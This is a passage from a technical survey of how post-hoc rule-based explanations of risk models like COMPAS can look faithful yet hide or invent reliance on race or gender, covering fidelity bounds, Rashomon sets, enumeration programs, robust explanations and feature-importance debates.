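One formula covers both causes. Let $z$ stand for all of a defendant's features except race, and let $r(z)$ be the share of defendants with those features whom the model labels risky. The lowest error that any rules can have without mentioning race is

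$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\min\{r(z),\ 1-r(z)\}\big]$$

The term in brackets is zero if race makes no difference to the label of people with features $z$. It is also zero if everyone with those features has the same race. This second case occurs in Theorem 3.1, where a rule can leave out $x_2$ and fit the model just as well, even though giving $x_2$ the opposite sign would change every output.

The two causes can also combine. If gender changes a model's label for only 20% of defendants, and a proxy for gender is wrong about a tenth of those, replacing gender with the proxy causes errors on only 2% of all defendants, so even a mediocre proxy is enough for 98% fidelity.

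In the bail study, rules that left out race and gender had fidelity only about 0.7 percentage points lower than rules that included them. This could be because the other features are good proxies for race and gender, or because the model's race rules changed few labels. The study doesn't show which, since Lakkaraju and Bastani report neither how well the other features predict race and gender nor how often race or gender changes the model's label.

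### A bound for the general case

Theorem 3.2 gives conditions under which a potentially misleading explanation of a model $B$ must exist. It involves three sets of rules and a second model:

- $E$ is the best explanation of $B$ among all the rule sets under consideration, whatever features it uses.
- $B_+$ is the acceptable model that comes closest to $B$. It can be as complicated as necessary.
- $E'$ is the best explanation of $B_+$ among all the rule sets.
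- $E_+$ is the best explanation of $B_+$ among the acceptable rule sets.

Lakkaraju and Bastani then define two costs. The *restriction error*, $e_R = L(B_+, B)$, is how far an acceptable model must depart from $B$. It is small if the permitted features can replace the prohibited ones. The *acceptable relative error* is

$$e_A = L(E_+, B_+) - L(E', B_+)$$

It measures how much worse the explanation of $B_+$ becomes when the rules have to be acceptable too.

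The paper prints this difference the other way round, as $L(E',B_+) - L(E_+,B_+)$, and states that it is at least zero. That is a mistake. $E'$ is the best of all the rule sets, so its error can't be larger than that of $E_+$, and the printed difference is never positive. The proof needs the form given here. (The printed proof also describes $E'$ as the explanation that maximizes the error, where it should be the one that minimizes it.)

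With the sign corrected, the bound is

$$L(E_+, B) \le L(E,B) + 2e_R + e_A$$

If users would not trust $B$ itself, and the right-hand side is within their tolerance for error, then $E_+$ is potentially misleading.

The proof mostly uses the inequality from the comparison of two explanations: the error between two functions is at most the sum of their errors relative to a third.

$$
\begin{aligned}
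L(E_+,B) &\le L(E_+,B_+) + e_R \\
&= L(E',B_+) + e_A + e_R \\
&\le L(E,B_+) + e_A + e_R \\
&\le L(E,B) + 2e_R + e_A
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line compares $E_+$ with $B$ through $B_+$. The second substitutes the definition of $e_A$. The third holds because $E'$ explains $B_+$ at least as well as any other rule set, including $E$. The last compares $E$ with $B_+$ through $B$, which adds $e_R$ again.

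$E_+$ is the best acceptable explanation of $B_+$, not of $B$. But the best acceptable explanation of $B$ matches $B$ at least as well as $E_+$ does, so the bound holds for it too.

Suppose the best explanation of a model is wrong about 1% of defendants, the restriction error is also 1%, and the acceptable relative error is 0.5%. The bound is $0.01 + 0.02 + 0.005 = 0.035$, so there is an acceptable explanation with a fidelity of at least 96.5%. According to the paper's prediction, a user satisfied with 95% fidelity would trust the model after seeing that explanation.

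The true error can be much lower than the bound. In the gender example, the model is a simple rule, so it can serve as its own explanation and $L(E,B)$ is 0. The closest model without gender is the three-proxy vote, provided the court has no other useful features and men and women are about equally common. This gives $e_R = 0.028$. If users also expect no particular features, any rules without gender are acceptable, and $e_A = 0$ because the vote is itself a short rule list. The theorem then guarantees an error of at most 5.6%, twice the actual 2.8%.

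A rule set can include desired features without losing much fidelity, because it can mention them in conditions that never change a label. The method that Lakkaraju and Bastani used to build the bail rules rewards a rule set for each desired feature it includes, whether or not the model uses that feature.

### Where the argument breaks down

If a prohibited feature has no proxies and often changes the model's label, rules that omit it can't be very faithful. Suppose 30% of defendants are Black and race is independent of every other feature. Wherever race changes the label, rules that omit race must disagree with the model about either the Black defendants or everyone else, so they are wrong about at least 30% of the defendants affected. If race changes the label for 40% of all defendants, the rules are wrong about at least 12% of them, and their fidelity is at most 88%.

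In such a dataset, fidelity would be evidence about how much the model uses race. Rules that omitted race and had a fidelity of 98.2% would show that race changes the label of at most 6% of defendants, since $0.018 / 0.3 = 0.06$. So the fact that the rules omit race can support the conclusion that the model hardly uses it, but only if nothing else in the data predicts race. That is hard to believe of records that include wages, housing, education and arrests.

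Very short rules also limit how well proxies can replace prohibited features. The best short explanation of $B_+$ can need a prohibited feature even though $B_+$ doesn't use one, and $e_A$ is then larger than Lakkaraju and Bastani expect. They reasonably expect it to be close to zero, because a good explanation of $B_+$ shouldn't need features that $B_+$ doesn't use. Suppose an explanation of the three-proxy vote may test only one feature. The rule "if tall, then risky" agrees with the vote unless name and occupation together outvote height, which happens for 9% of defendants. The rule "if male, then risky" disagrees with the vote for only 2.8%. The best one-feature explanation is therefore a rule about gender, although the model doesn't use gender. Here $e_A$ is $0.09 - 0.028 = 0.062$, and the theorem's bound on the error rises to 11.8%. The height rule's actual error as an explanation of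 the original model is 10%.

A strict fidelity threshold excludes some misleading explanations but is hard to choose in advance. In the bail study, a threshold of 98.5% would have admitted the set of rules that mentions race and excluded both sets that don't. At 98%, one of the sets without race would also have passed, and at 99% all three would have failed. With better proxies for race, the gap in fidelity could disappear, as it does in Theorem 3.1.

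Experiments on real data suggest that the limits matter. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) trained random forests to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, using the Adult census data, and whether a defendant will reoffend, using ProPublica's Florida records. They then searched for rule lists that matched each forest but looked fairer, restricting the lists' outputs rather than their features. They measured unfairness as the difference in how often a model gave the positive prediction to two groups, which were men and women in the census data and white and other defendants in the Florida data. They kept the lists that were at most half as unfair as the forest.

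The best of these lists had a fidelity of 90.8% on the census data and 74.8% on the Florida data. The Florida list disagrees with the forest on about one person in four, so a user with almost any fidelity requirement would reject it. Some fidelity was lost by making the lists look fairer, and some by imitating a forest with only a few rules. Aïvodji and colleagues found that more complex lists were more faithful. An auditing tool that ranks features by importance placed gender second for the census forest but last for the list that imitated it. In the Florida data, race fell from fifth place to thirteenth.

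### Faithful rules that mention race when the model ignores it

The error $L(E,B)$ stays the same if the explanation and the model are swapped. In Theorem 3.1, the model could instead test the desired feature $x_1$ and the explanation the prohibited feature $x_2$, still with 100% fidelity. The explanation would then make an acceptable model look unacceptable.

The three-proxy vote shows how this could happen without any intent to deceive. An auditor who asks for the simplest accurate summary of that model gets "if male, then risky", with a fidelity of 97.2%. The auditor would be wrong to conclude that the model depends on gender, since changing only a defendant's gender never changes the label. The auditor still has reason to worry, because the model labels 97.2% of men risky and only 2.8% of women.

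Rudin's objection to ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS is a real dispute of this kind, and Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) provide the data behind it in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*. They repeated ProPublica's regression and also found a large coefficient for race. But the regression assumes that the score changes linearly with age. When they plotted the scores of Florida defendants against age, the lowest score at each age followed a curve. They estimated that the general risk score falls by 0.056 points a year up to age 33, by 0.032 a year from then until 50, and by 0.021 a year after that.

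Black defendants in these records tend to be younger than white defendants, and race also correlates with criminal history. COMPAS scores change steeply with age among young defendants, which a straight line can't capture. Adding a race term can therefore improve the fit by compensating for the error, even if COMPAS never uses race.

To test this, Rudin and colleagues subtracted their age curve from the scores and trained four kinds of model to predict the remainder, once with race and once without. They did this for both the general score and the violent crime score. For the most accurate kind of model on the general score, the typical prediction error was 0.506 with race and 0.520 without. None of the eight comparisons showed a larger difference. Every accurate model that used race therefore had a counterpart without race that was almost as accurate. They hypothesized that COMPAS depends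 at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

That hypothesis is plausible, but the same data can't confirm it. Adding race improved the predictions slightly in all eight comparisons. However, the researchers lacked answers to the 12 questionnaire items on work and education and the 10 on substance abuse, and they expected those answers to correlate strongly with race. The improvement could come from COMPAS using race, or from race standing in for the missing answers.

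## How many faithful explanations a model can have

Lakkaraju and Bastani built three explanations of their bail model, but there are probably many more that fit about as well. A *Rashomon set*, named after the effect Breiman described, contains all models that fit some data almost as well as the best one. If the data are a black box's outputs, the models in the set are the faithful explanations of that black box. A set can be far too large to read, but programs can list, count or sample its members.

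### The Rashomon set of a black box

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define the set by a class of models $\mathcal{F}$, a reference model $f_{\text{ref}}$ and a tolerance $\varepsilon$:

$$\mathcal{R}(\varepsilon) = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : \mathbb{E}\,L(f,Z) \le \mathbb{E}\,L(f_{\text{ref}},Z) + \varepsilon \}$$

Here $Z$ is a case together with its true outcome, and $L$ is the loss, such as 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The reference is often the best model in the class. To get explanations of a black box $B$, we replace the true outcome with $B$'s output:

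$$\mathcal{R}_B(\varepsilon) = \{ E \in \mathcal{E} : L(E,B) \le L(E^*,B) + \varepsilon \}$$

$\mathcal{E}$ is the class of rule sets we allow, and $E^*$ is the most faithful of them. Mairhöfer and colleagues call this substitution *oracle coaching* when it is used to fit a single surrogate.

If the 98.9% rule set is the best explanation of the bail model, a tolerance of one percentage point admits the 98.2% set and excludes the 97.3% set. But some papers state the tolerance as a fraction of the best score. A 5% tolerance of this kind raises the permitted error from 1.1% to only 1.155%, which excludes both sets. Many programs also add a size penalty to the error. With a penalty of 0.02 per rule, an explanation with one fewer rule can be wrong about another 2% of cases and still get the same score.

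Faithful explanations of the same model can use different features because, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes, most surrogates have to agree with the black box only on a finite set of cases.

### Twenty explanations of one simple model

The bail model that labels men risky and women not risky has many equally faithful explanations if the court's records contain six proxies for gender instead of three, each still right 90% of the time with independent errors. A majority vote among any three proxies still has a fidelity of 97.2%, and there are $\binom{6}{3} = 20$ ways to choose the three. If the allowed explanations are votes among three proxies, all 20 tie for best, so they are in the set even at a tolerance of zero. Each proxy appears in only half of them.

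Two votes that have no proxy in common give a defendant the same label if both match the model or both miss it:

$$0.972^2 + 0.028^2 \approx 0.946$$

The two votes agree on 94.6% of defendants even though they share no features. Two votes that share two of their three proxies agree on 96.8%. It would therefore be hard to tell from outputs alone whether two explanations used nearly the same features or entirely different ones.

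There is more disagreement across the whole set than in any one pair. For 88.6% of defendants, at most one of the six proxies is wrong, so all 20 votes match the model. Nearly all of the other 11.4% get "risky" from some votes and "not risky" from others. Each vote is wrong about only 2.8% of defendants, but the votes are not all wrong about the same people.

The number of explanations grows quickly with the number of proxies. Ten proxies give 120 votes among three, and twenty give 1,140.

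### Listing every good rule list

For realistic data, a computer has to search for the members. Mata, Kanamori and Arimura (2022), in *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists*, introduced CorelsEnum, a program that finds every rule list up to a chosen length whose error is within a chosen limit. It works as follows:

1. Start with an empty list.
2. Complete the current list with a default answer, trying both "Yes" and "No". Output each version whose error is within the limit.
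3. If the list has reached the maximum length, go back and try another branch.
4. Otherwise, extend the list by one rule, trying every available condition with each answer. Count the errors that the rules have made so far, ignoring the people whom no rule covers yet. If these errors already exceed the limit, discard the extended list and every list that begins with it.
5. Return to step 2 with each extended list that remains.

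Step 4 is safe because later rules can't correct earlier ones. If the limit is 36% and the first rule gives the wrong answer for 40% of people, every list that starts with that rule has an error of at least 40%. The program also skips lists that only reorder neighboring rules with the same answer, since the order of such rules doesn't affect the predictions.

CorelsEnum explores one branch to its end before starting the next, so it stores only the current branch. An earlier method stored every combination of conditions it had found. In the test by Mata and colleagues, that method found 40 lists in about 6,000 seconds, while CorelsEnum found 23,354 in 1,058 seconds.

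The test used the Florida criminal records that ProPublica published, usually called the COMPAS dataset. The lists predicted whether a person would reoffend within two years, using 64 possible conditions and at most three rules, including the default. The number of lists rose with the tolerance, from 5,679 within nine percentage points of the best error to 11,446 within ten and about 23,000 within fifteen.

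The largest counts are a poor measure of how many good lists exist. The best list was wrong for 34.8% of people, and a list that always answers "No" was wrong for 44.8%. A tolerance of ten points therefore admits lists that are no better than giving everyone the same answer. The program found the same number of lists, 23,354, with no limit on the error.

At a tolerance of one point, one list in the set disagreed with the best list's prediction for 11% of people (the *discrepancy*). For 29% of people, at least one list in the set disagreed with the best list (the *ambiguity*).

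Mata and colleagues print two of the lists they found. The first has an accuracy of 62.5%:

1. If the person has juvenile felonies and the current charge is a felony, then Yes.
2. If the person has no juvenile misdemeanors and more than three prior offenses, then Yes.

Otherwise: No.

The other has an accuracy of 60.9%:

1. If the person is male and has juvenile crimes, then Yes.
2. If the person is aged 18–20 and has no prior offenses, then Yes.

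Otherwise: No.

These lists give different answers for 32.5% of people. A 45-year-old man with five prior offenses and no juvenile record gets "Yes" from the 62.5% list and "No" from the 60.9% list. A 19-year-old woman with no record gets the opposite answers. Only the 60.9% list includes sex or age.

### From predicting outcomes to explaining a model

The COMPAS lists are rival predictions of what people will do, and they are wrong about more than a third of them. That leaves a lot of room for contradiction. If the best member of a set has error $e^*$, the inequality for two explanations limits how far any other member can differ from it:

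$$L(E,E^*) \le 2e^* + \varepsilon$$

For the COMPAS lists at a tolerance of one point, the limit is $2 \times 34.8\% + 1\% = 70.6\%$, so the inequality hardly restricts them. For the bail explanations, $e^* = 1.1\%$ and the limit is 3.2%, so the discrepancy of 11% couldn't occur among explanations that faithful.

High fidelity constrains ambiguity less. If fifty explanations each mispredicted the model's output for a different 2% of defendants, together they would mispredict it for every defendant. High fidelity also places no general limit on how much the explanations can differ in the features they use, as the votes with no proxy in common show.

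No published study seems to list all the faithful rule-based explanations of a real black box. *Towards consistency of rule-based explainer and black box model* (2024) reported finding no earlier research even on whether black boxes and the rules that approximate them decide on the same basis. The technical obstacle is small, since CorelsEnum would run unchanged with a model's outputs in place of the recorded outcomes. Until someone does this, we don't know how many explanations a typical black box has at 98% fidelity. Studies of how someone could pick a flattering explanation, such as the one by Aïvodji and colleagues, show that a model can have several faithful explanations but do not count them all.

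### Counting and sampling without a full list

Listing every rule set becomes impractical when there are too many. Ciaperoni, Xiao and Gionis (2024), in *Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models*, study sets of unordered rules that all predict "Yes", with "No" as the default. Fifty candidate rules can form about $10^{15}$ sets. They offer one program that lists every set whose score is within a threshold and another that estimates how many such sets there are.

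The estimate relies on random *parity constraints*. Each constraint picks a random subset of the candidate rules and keeps only the rule sets that contain an odd number of them, or only those that contain an even number. On average, this removes half of the members. Ten constraints divide the Rashomon set into 1,024 cells of roughly equal size. If the program finds 15 members in one cell, it estimates a total of $15 \times 1{,}024 = 15{,}360$. It repeats this with new random constraints and takes the median of the estimates. Drawing a random member from a random cell samples the whole set nearly uniformly.

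On a small problem with credit data, the estimate was 2,810 and the true number was 2,807. Listing all the members took 0.07 seconds, while estimating their number took 1.6. The estimate saves time only when the threshold is loose and the set is large. Ciaperoni and colleagues explored sets with up to $10^8$ members and found that their size grows exponentially with the threshold.

Their larger counts have the same weakness as those from CorelsEnum. A rule set's score was its error plus 0.1 for each rule, and the thresholds for the COMPAS data ran from 0.5 to 1.1. A set with no rules predicts "No" for everyone and scores about 0.45, so it would pass all of these thresholds. The experiments show how well the programs scale, but not how many useful rule sets exist.

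In a case study with 2,003 rule sets for the COMPAS data, samples of 400 closely reproduced how often each feature appeared in the full collection. A random sample of 400 would estimate these frequencies to within about five percentage points even if the collection had $10^8$ members. But it is likely to miss rare explanations. If one explanation in 10,000 mentions race, there is a 96% chance that none of the 400 do. An auditor who wants to know whether *any* faithful explanation mentions race therefore needs a directed search.

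### Faster methods for decision trees

Most recent progress concerns decision trees, which are branching series of yes-or-no questions about an input's features. Each path through the questions ends in an answer, called a leaf, and can be read as an if-then rule. There are about $8.4 \times 10^{18}$ possible trees with 20 features and up to four questions per path.

Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues (2025) note in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* that with only ten features and the same depth, a Rashomon set can exceed $10^{12}$ trees. Their program, SORTD, therefore produces the best trees first, so users can stop when they have enough. It builds each tree by combining solutions for the two sides of a question. If the best solution on each side scores 0.10, the best tree scores 0.20. If the next-best solutions score 0.40 on the left and 0.32 on the right, the second tree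 combines 0.10 with 0.32 for a score of 0.42, and the third combines 0.40 with 0.10 for a score of 0.50.

*From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) introduced PRAXIS, which gives up exactness for speed. For each possible question, PRAXIS quickly builds a reasonably good tree on either side and drops the question if the trees' combined score exceeds the limit. This can lose a few members of the set, because a slower search might have found trees with scores low enough to stay within the limit. On the datasets where the full set was known, PRAXIS found more than 98% of the trees on average. The table compares it with SORTD and with TreeFARMS, an older exact method. A dash means a program needed more than 90 hours or 200 gigabytes of memory.

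| Dataset | Cases | Yes-or-no features | PRAXIS | SORTD | TreeFARMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 4,966 | 44 | 0.09 seconds | 7 seconds | 65 seconds |
| Churn | 5,000 | 472 | 35 seconds | 34 hours | – |
| Higgs | 11,000,000 | 84 | 40 minutes | – | – |

An alternative that needs less computation is to run an ordinary decision-tree algorithm on many random resamples of the data and collect the resulting trees. Heile and colleagues found that, on four large datasets, this missed most of the trees PRAXIS found.

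All these programs require yes-or-no features, so someone must first turn a number such as wages into questions such as "at least $50,000?" A common shortcut allows only three cutoffs per feature. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026) show in *ArborEnum* that coarse cutoffs can hide many trees, important features and conflicting predictions, and they give the first exact method that uses every cutoff in the data. Explanations have the same problem. The bail model has a rule about wages of at least $70,000. If the only cutoffs were $50,000 and $90,000, rules about wages would fit the model less well, and the feature might disappear from the set.

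Methods for rule-based models are less developed than those for trees. *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) reports that exact methods for rule-based models still scale poorly as the tolerance, the number of candidate rules or the permitted number of rules grows. *Falling Trees* (2026) found no existing method for *falling* rule lists, in which the estimated risk decreases from each rule to the next, so it adapted a search for the single best list. Tree methods can help in some cases, because a rule list is a tree in which every question leads to an answer on at least one side. A modified version of PRAXIS is guaranteed to find every good rule list, up to a chosen length, in which each rule tests a single feature.

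### What a whole set can reveal about a feature

Once a program has produced the set, an auditor can check whether a feature appears in every explanation. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) recommends a similar check for people choosing a model to predict reoffending. They should look for an accurate model that uses neither race nor gender, and use it if there is one. This advice doesn't apply to choosing an explanation, because if a court's model uses race, switching to an explanation that omits race hides that use without ending it.

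If every faithful explanation mentions race, no allowed set of rules can match the model as well without it. This does not prove that the model uses race. Among one-feature explanations of the three-proxy vote, the gender rule has a fidelity of 97.2% and the next best has 91%. With a tolerance of five points, every faithful explanation therefore mentions gender, even though the model ignores it.

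The share of explanations that mention a feature is harder to interpret because it depends on how the program counts them. If wages have 20 possible cutoffs and gender has only one, a single idea about wages can appear in 20 nearly identical lists. A feature's appearance in 80% of explanations therefore doesn't mean there is an 80% chance that the model uses it.

Fisher and colleagues propose measuring how much each member relies on a feature. They scramble the feature's values across people, so that it no longer carries any information, and compare the expected losses:

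$$MR(f) = \frac{\text{expected loss of } f \text{ with the feature scrambled}}{\text{expected loss of } f \text{ with the original data}}$$

*Model reliance* is 1 if scrambling the feature makes no difference to the loss and 2 if it doubles the loss. The lowest and highest values in the Rashomon set form a range called *model class reliance*. If the lower end is well above 1, every good model in the class relies on the feature.

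For the 20 votes, the loss is the error relative to the black box. Suppose men and women are equally common and we scramble height. A vote that uses height is now wrong for the 1% of defendants on whom the other two proxies are both wrong, and for half of the 18% on whom they disagree. Its error rises from 2.8% to 10%, so its reliance on height is about 3.6. The ten votes that don't use height have a reliance of 1. The range is thus 1 to 3.6 for height, and the same for each of the other five proxies. Every vote has a reliance of 1 on gender, even though the black box uses only gender.

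The range for gender does not contain the true value because the votes were not allowed to use gender. Fisher and colleagues rule this out by assuming that at least one well-performing model in the class relies on the feature as much as the black box does. They applied the method to COMPAS by fitting flexible, non-rule-based models to the published scores instead of to later arrests. No existing study comes closer to analyzing all faithful explanations of a real black box. They concluded that race, sex and their possible proxies were probably not the dominant factors in the score. This fits the hypothesis of Rudin and colleagues that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race, but both studies used records from the same Florida county, and a factor can matter without being dominant.

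Correlated features widen the range, since a model can do well by relying on either one. Fisher and colleagues therefore define a conditional version of the measure, which scrambles a feature only among people whose other features are the same. This avoids impossible combinations, such as a defendant who owns a house and pays rent in records where nobody does both, but it measures only the information that no other feature supplies. In the example where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, everyone with the same $x_1$ also has the same $x_2$, so scrambling $x_2$ among them changes nothing, and the measured reliance on $x_2$ would be zero even for a model that tests only $x_2$.

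The ranges can also depend on the sample of data. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) found that existing importance measures for Rashomon sets were unstable. An auditor who reports a range from one sample of defendants should check whether another sample gives a similar range.

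## Whether tests can show which explanation is right

When two faithful explanations disagree about what would happen if one feature changed, anyone who can run the model can find out which is right by changing that feature in a case, keeping everything else the same, and checking which explanation matches the output. But some of the altered cases resemble no real person, and researchers disagree about what the model's output for such a case means.

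### Changing one feature at a time

Let $x$ be a case and $x'$ the same case with one feature changed. If we code the labels as 0 and 1, an explanation $E$ of a model $B$ passes the test on this case when

$$E(x') - E(x) = B(x') - B(x)$$

In the example behind Theorem 3.1, the model outputs 1 if $x_2 \ge 0$, the explanation outputs 1 if $x_1 \ge 0$, and the two numbers are equal in all the data. This is what happens to the case $x_1 = x_2 = 1$:

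| Change | Model's output | Explanation's output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| $x_1$ becomes −1 | 1 | 0 |
| $x_2$ becomes −1 | 0 | 1 |

Either change alone shows that the explanation is wrong. A tester can also remove the correlation between the features across the whole dataset by drawing $x_1$ and $x_2$ independently. Their signs then match only half the time, so the explanation's fidelity falls from 100% to 50%, while a rule that tested $x_2$ would stay at 100%.

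The test for the bail model is to run it again with the defendant's race changed. One changed label, such as James's, proves that the model depends on race. Unchanged labels are weaker evidence that it doesn't, because if race affects the label of 1% of defendants, a random sample of 300 has a 5% chance of containing none of them ($0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$). The test can also miss a feature's role in a particular person's label. If two rules label a defendant "risky", for example, the label can stay the same when changing a feature stops only one of them from applying.

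A tester can answer the question about race without an explanation, but an explanation can help them decide which inputs to change. With a model like COMPAS, which has more than 130 inputs, a tester could change each input in turn, but testing every pair is harder because 130 inputs form 8,385 pairs. The tester also needs access to the model. The researchers who argued about COMPAS and race couldn't run the test because they had only recorded scores.

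### Building explanations that survive the test

Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020), in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, turned this idea into a method for building explanations. They start from the same example with $x_1$ and $x_2$, and trace the problem to the usual practice of maximizing fidelity on a single distribution of cases. Their method, ROPE (Robust Post hoc Explanations), looks for the explanation with the lowest error under the worst of many shifts:

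$$\min_{E}\ \max_{\delta \in \Delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\big[\ell(E(x+\delta),\, B(x+\delta))\big]$$

Here $\delta$ is a list of changes, one for each feature, and $\ell$ is the loss. The set $\Delta$ contains every list in which no feature changes by more than $\delta_{\max}$ and the sizes of the changes add up to at most $s_0$.

In this formula, everyone's features shift by the same amounts. The worst such shift is hard to compute, so ROPE uses the worst change for each case separately:

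$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \ell(E(x+\delta),\, B(x+\delta))\Big]$$

This *worst-case error* is at least as large as the error under any single shift. Suppose the numbers in the example have a standard deviation of 1 and may change by up to 1. If everyone's $x_2$ falls by 1, the explanation and the model differ on the cases that started between 0 and 1, about 34% of the total. If each case gets its own worst change, they differ on the cases that started between −1 and 1, about 68%. A rule that tests $x_2$ has a worst-case error of zero.

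A low worst-case error guarantees that an explanation is nearly right about one-feature changes. Lakkaraju and colleagues prove this as Proposition 3.6. Suppose the outputs are numbers, the loss is the absolute difference between them, and the worst-case error is $e$. Let $x'$ be $x$ after a permitted change to one feature. Then

$$
\begin{aligned}
&\big|\,(E(x')-E(x)) - (B(x')-B(x))\,\big| \\
&\quad= \big|\,(E(x')-B(x')) - (E(x)-B(x))\,\big| \\
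&\quad\le |E(x')-B(x')| + |E(x)-B(x)|
\end{aligned}
$$

The second line only rearranges the terms. Averaged over all cases, each term in the last line is at most $e$, because changing one feature and changing nothing are both permitted. So the average mismatch between the explanation's change and the model's change is at most $2e$.

The worst-case error covers altered defendants, which an ordinary fidelity score does not. Suppose rules that omit race have a worst-case error of 2%, and the permitted changes include a change of race. Then changing a defendant's race would change the model's label for at most 4% of defendants.

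The rule-building version of ROPE only approximates this worst-case error. It tries a random sample of changes and checks whether a rule covers the original case, but not whether it still covers the altered one, so it can penalize a correct rule. For example, the rule "if $x_2 \ge 0$, then 1" counts as wrong for a case with $x_2 = 0.1$ if a sampled change makes $x_2$ negative, even though the rule no longer applies after that change. Anyone who wants to use the $2e$ guarantee has to measure the worst-case error of the finished rules separately.

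### How well ROPE works

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested ROPE on about 31,000 bail defendants from courts in two states, 19,000 students from two school districts and 22,000 patients from two California counties. For each dataset, they built explanations of a five-layer neural network using data from one state, district or county, then measured fidelity on that data and on data from the other.

| Explanation | Bail | School | Health |
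|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE | 75% → 59% | 66% → 51% | 79% → 61% |
| ROPE, one decision set | 64% → 61% | 65% → 63% | 73% → 69% |
| ROPE, several decision sets | 82% → 77% | 73% → 71% | 84% → 78% |

Fidelity fell by 21–23% of its starting value for MUSE and by 3–5% for a single ROPE decision set. On the bail data, much of this difference arises because ROPE started lower, at 64% compared with 75% for MUSE. ROPE's fidelity was only two points higher than MUSE's for defendants in the new state, but 12 points higher for the new students and 8 points higher for the new patients.

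The paper's claim that ROPE gains robustness without losing fidelity holds only for the version with several decision sets. That version sorts the cases into groups, fits a decision set to each, and labels a new case using the set whose representative case is nearest. This probably makes the explanation harder to use, since a reader must compare a new case with every representative case to know which rules apply.

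Moving from one state to another also differs from changing one feature. Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the problem of correlated features more directly in a simulation. When they changed the correlations between features, ROPE explanations lost less than 10% of their fidelity, and MUSE explanations lost the most of any method.

They also tried models whose rules they knew. They trained a decision set on bail data from one state, treated it as a black box, and built explanations of it from the other state's data. On average, a single ROPE set shared 6.23 rules and 15.87 features with the model, while MUSE shared 4.39 rules and 11.81 features. This is good evidence that robust explanations come closer to the model's actual rules. But the count doesn't penalize an explanation for including rules that the model lacks, and those extra rules would mislead someone about race.

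Another approach is to give the rule-building program a ranking of the features that matter most to the model. *Towards consistency of rule-based explainer and black box model* compares rules built with and without such a ranking on 30 datasets. Rules built without it agreed well with the models' decisions, but the overlap between their features and the models' top features averaged only 0.18–0.25, on a scale from 0 (none shared) to 1 (identical sets). With the ranking, the overlap rose to 0.68–0.76, but the rules agreed somewhat less with the models' decisions. The low figures somewhat overstate the problem, because they compare rules for individual cases with a ranking for the whole dataset. The rankings also came from methods that run the model on altered cases, so they are open to the main objection to one-feature tests.

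### Cases that could not exist

Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, object that changing one of several correlated features creates cases unlike any in the data. If a model's inputs include gender and pregnancy, for example, shuffling pregnancy across people creates pregnant men. The model has no data on such cases, so it has to extrapolate, and its predictions for them may be an artifact of the learning method.

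They show the effect in a simulation with two strongly correlated features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and an outcome that depends only on $x_1$. They trained a random forest on 200 cases. In regions with training data, the forest's predictions depended mostly on $x_1$. In the empty regions, where one feature is high and the other low, the predictions also depended on $x_2$. Scrambling $x_2$ moves many cases into these regions, so $x_2$ looks important.

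In a larger simulation with ten features, random forests and neural networks ranked two correlated features above three others that had the same true effect, and often above one whose effect was 20% larger. Linear models ranked all of them correctly because they extrapolate the same way everywhere.

Such a ranking correctly describes the forest, whose predictions change with $x_2$ in the empty regions, but not the first simulation's outcome, which $x_2$ doesn't affect. No case in the data falls in those regions, so a user of the forest may never see a prediction that $x_2$ has changed.

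Borgonovo, Cappelli, Rudin and colleagues (2026) make the same objection in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, using examples such as retired children. They propose changes that stay close to real data. One method predicts each feature from the others and scrambles only the part they can't predict. It works on a transformed scale so that no feature leaves its observed range.

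This avoids impossible cases such as retired children, but like Fisher and colleagues' conditional measure, it can't distinguish between the rival rules if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal. Borgonovo and colleagues note that one importance measure with unrestricted changes is zero if and only if the model doesn't depend on the feature. That guarantee no longer holds when the changes are restricted.

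A tester can at least find out which features have importance scores that rely on extrapolation. *TRIP* (2025) describes a statistical test that scrambles each feature and measures how far the altered cases move from the original data. A feature has this problem if scrambling it moves the cases further than scrambling a baseline feature that is independent of the rest.

### True to the model or true to the data

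Researchers have argued about the same problem in SHAP. SHAP measures a feature's contribution to a prediction by comparing the model's average output when the feature is known and when it is unknown, so it needs a way to fill in unknown features. The *interventional* version fills them in with values from the whole population, whatever values the known features have. The *observational* version uses only values that occur together with the known ones.

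In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) defend the interventional version with an example much like the one behind Theorem 3.1. Two features are always equal, and both are 0 half the time and 1 the other half. The model outputs $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$. When $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, the output is 1, which is ½ above the average. The interventional version credits the whole ½ to $x_1$. The observational version credits ¼ to each feature, because knowing $x_2$ is as informative as knowing $x_1$. It therefore credits a feature that the model doesn't use.

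Janzing and colleagues also answer the objection about impossible cases by distinguishing a person's real features from the values that someone enters into the program. There may be no pregnant men, but anyone can enter "male" and "pregnant", and the program will return an output. The inputs cause the output, so the effect of changing one input is well defined, but we can't infer from it what would happen if a real person changed.

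According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Aas, Jullum and Løland took the opposite view, preferring the observational version for managing risk because unrealistic cases can give correlated features implausibly large shares of the credit. A later compromise uses interventional changes but keeps only realistic combinations.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue that the choice between interventional and observational SHAP depends on the purpose, and they give an experiment favoring each. In the first, they trained a model to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by SHAP credit, and set the top features to the population average one by one. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. In the second, they took real gene measurements from leukemia patients and simulated a drug response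 that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The observational ranking found more of the 40.

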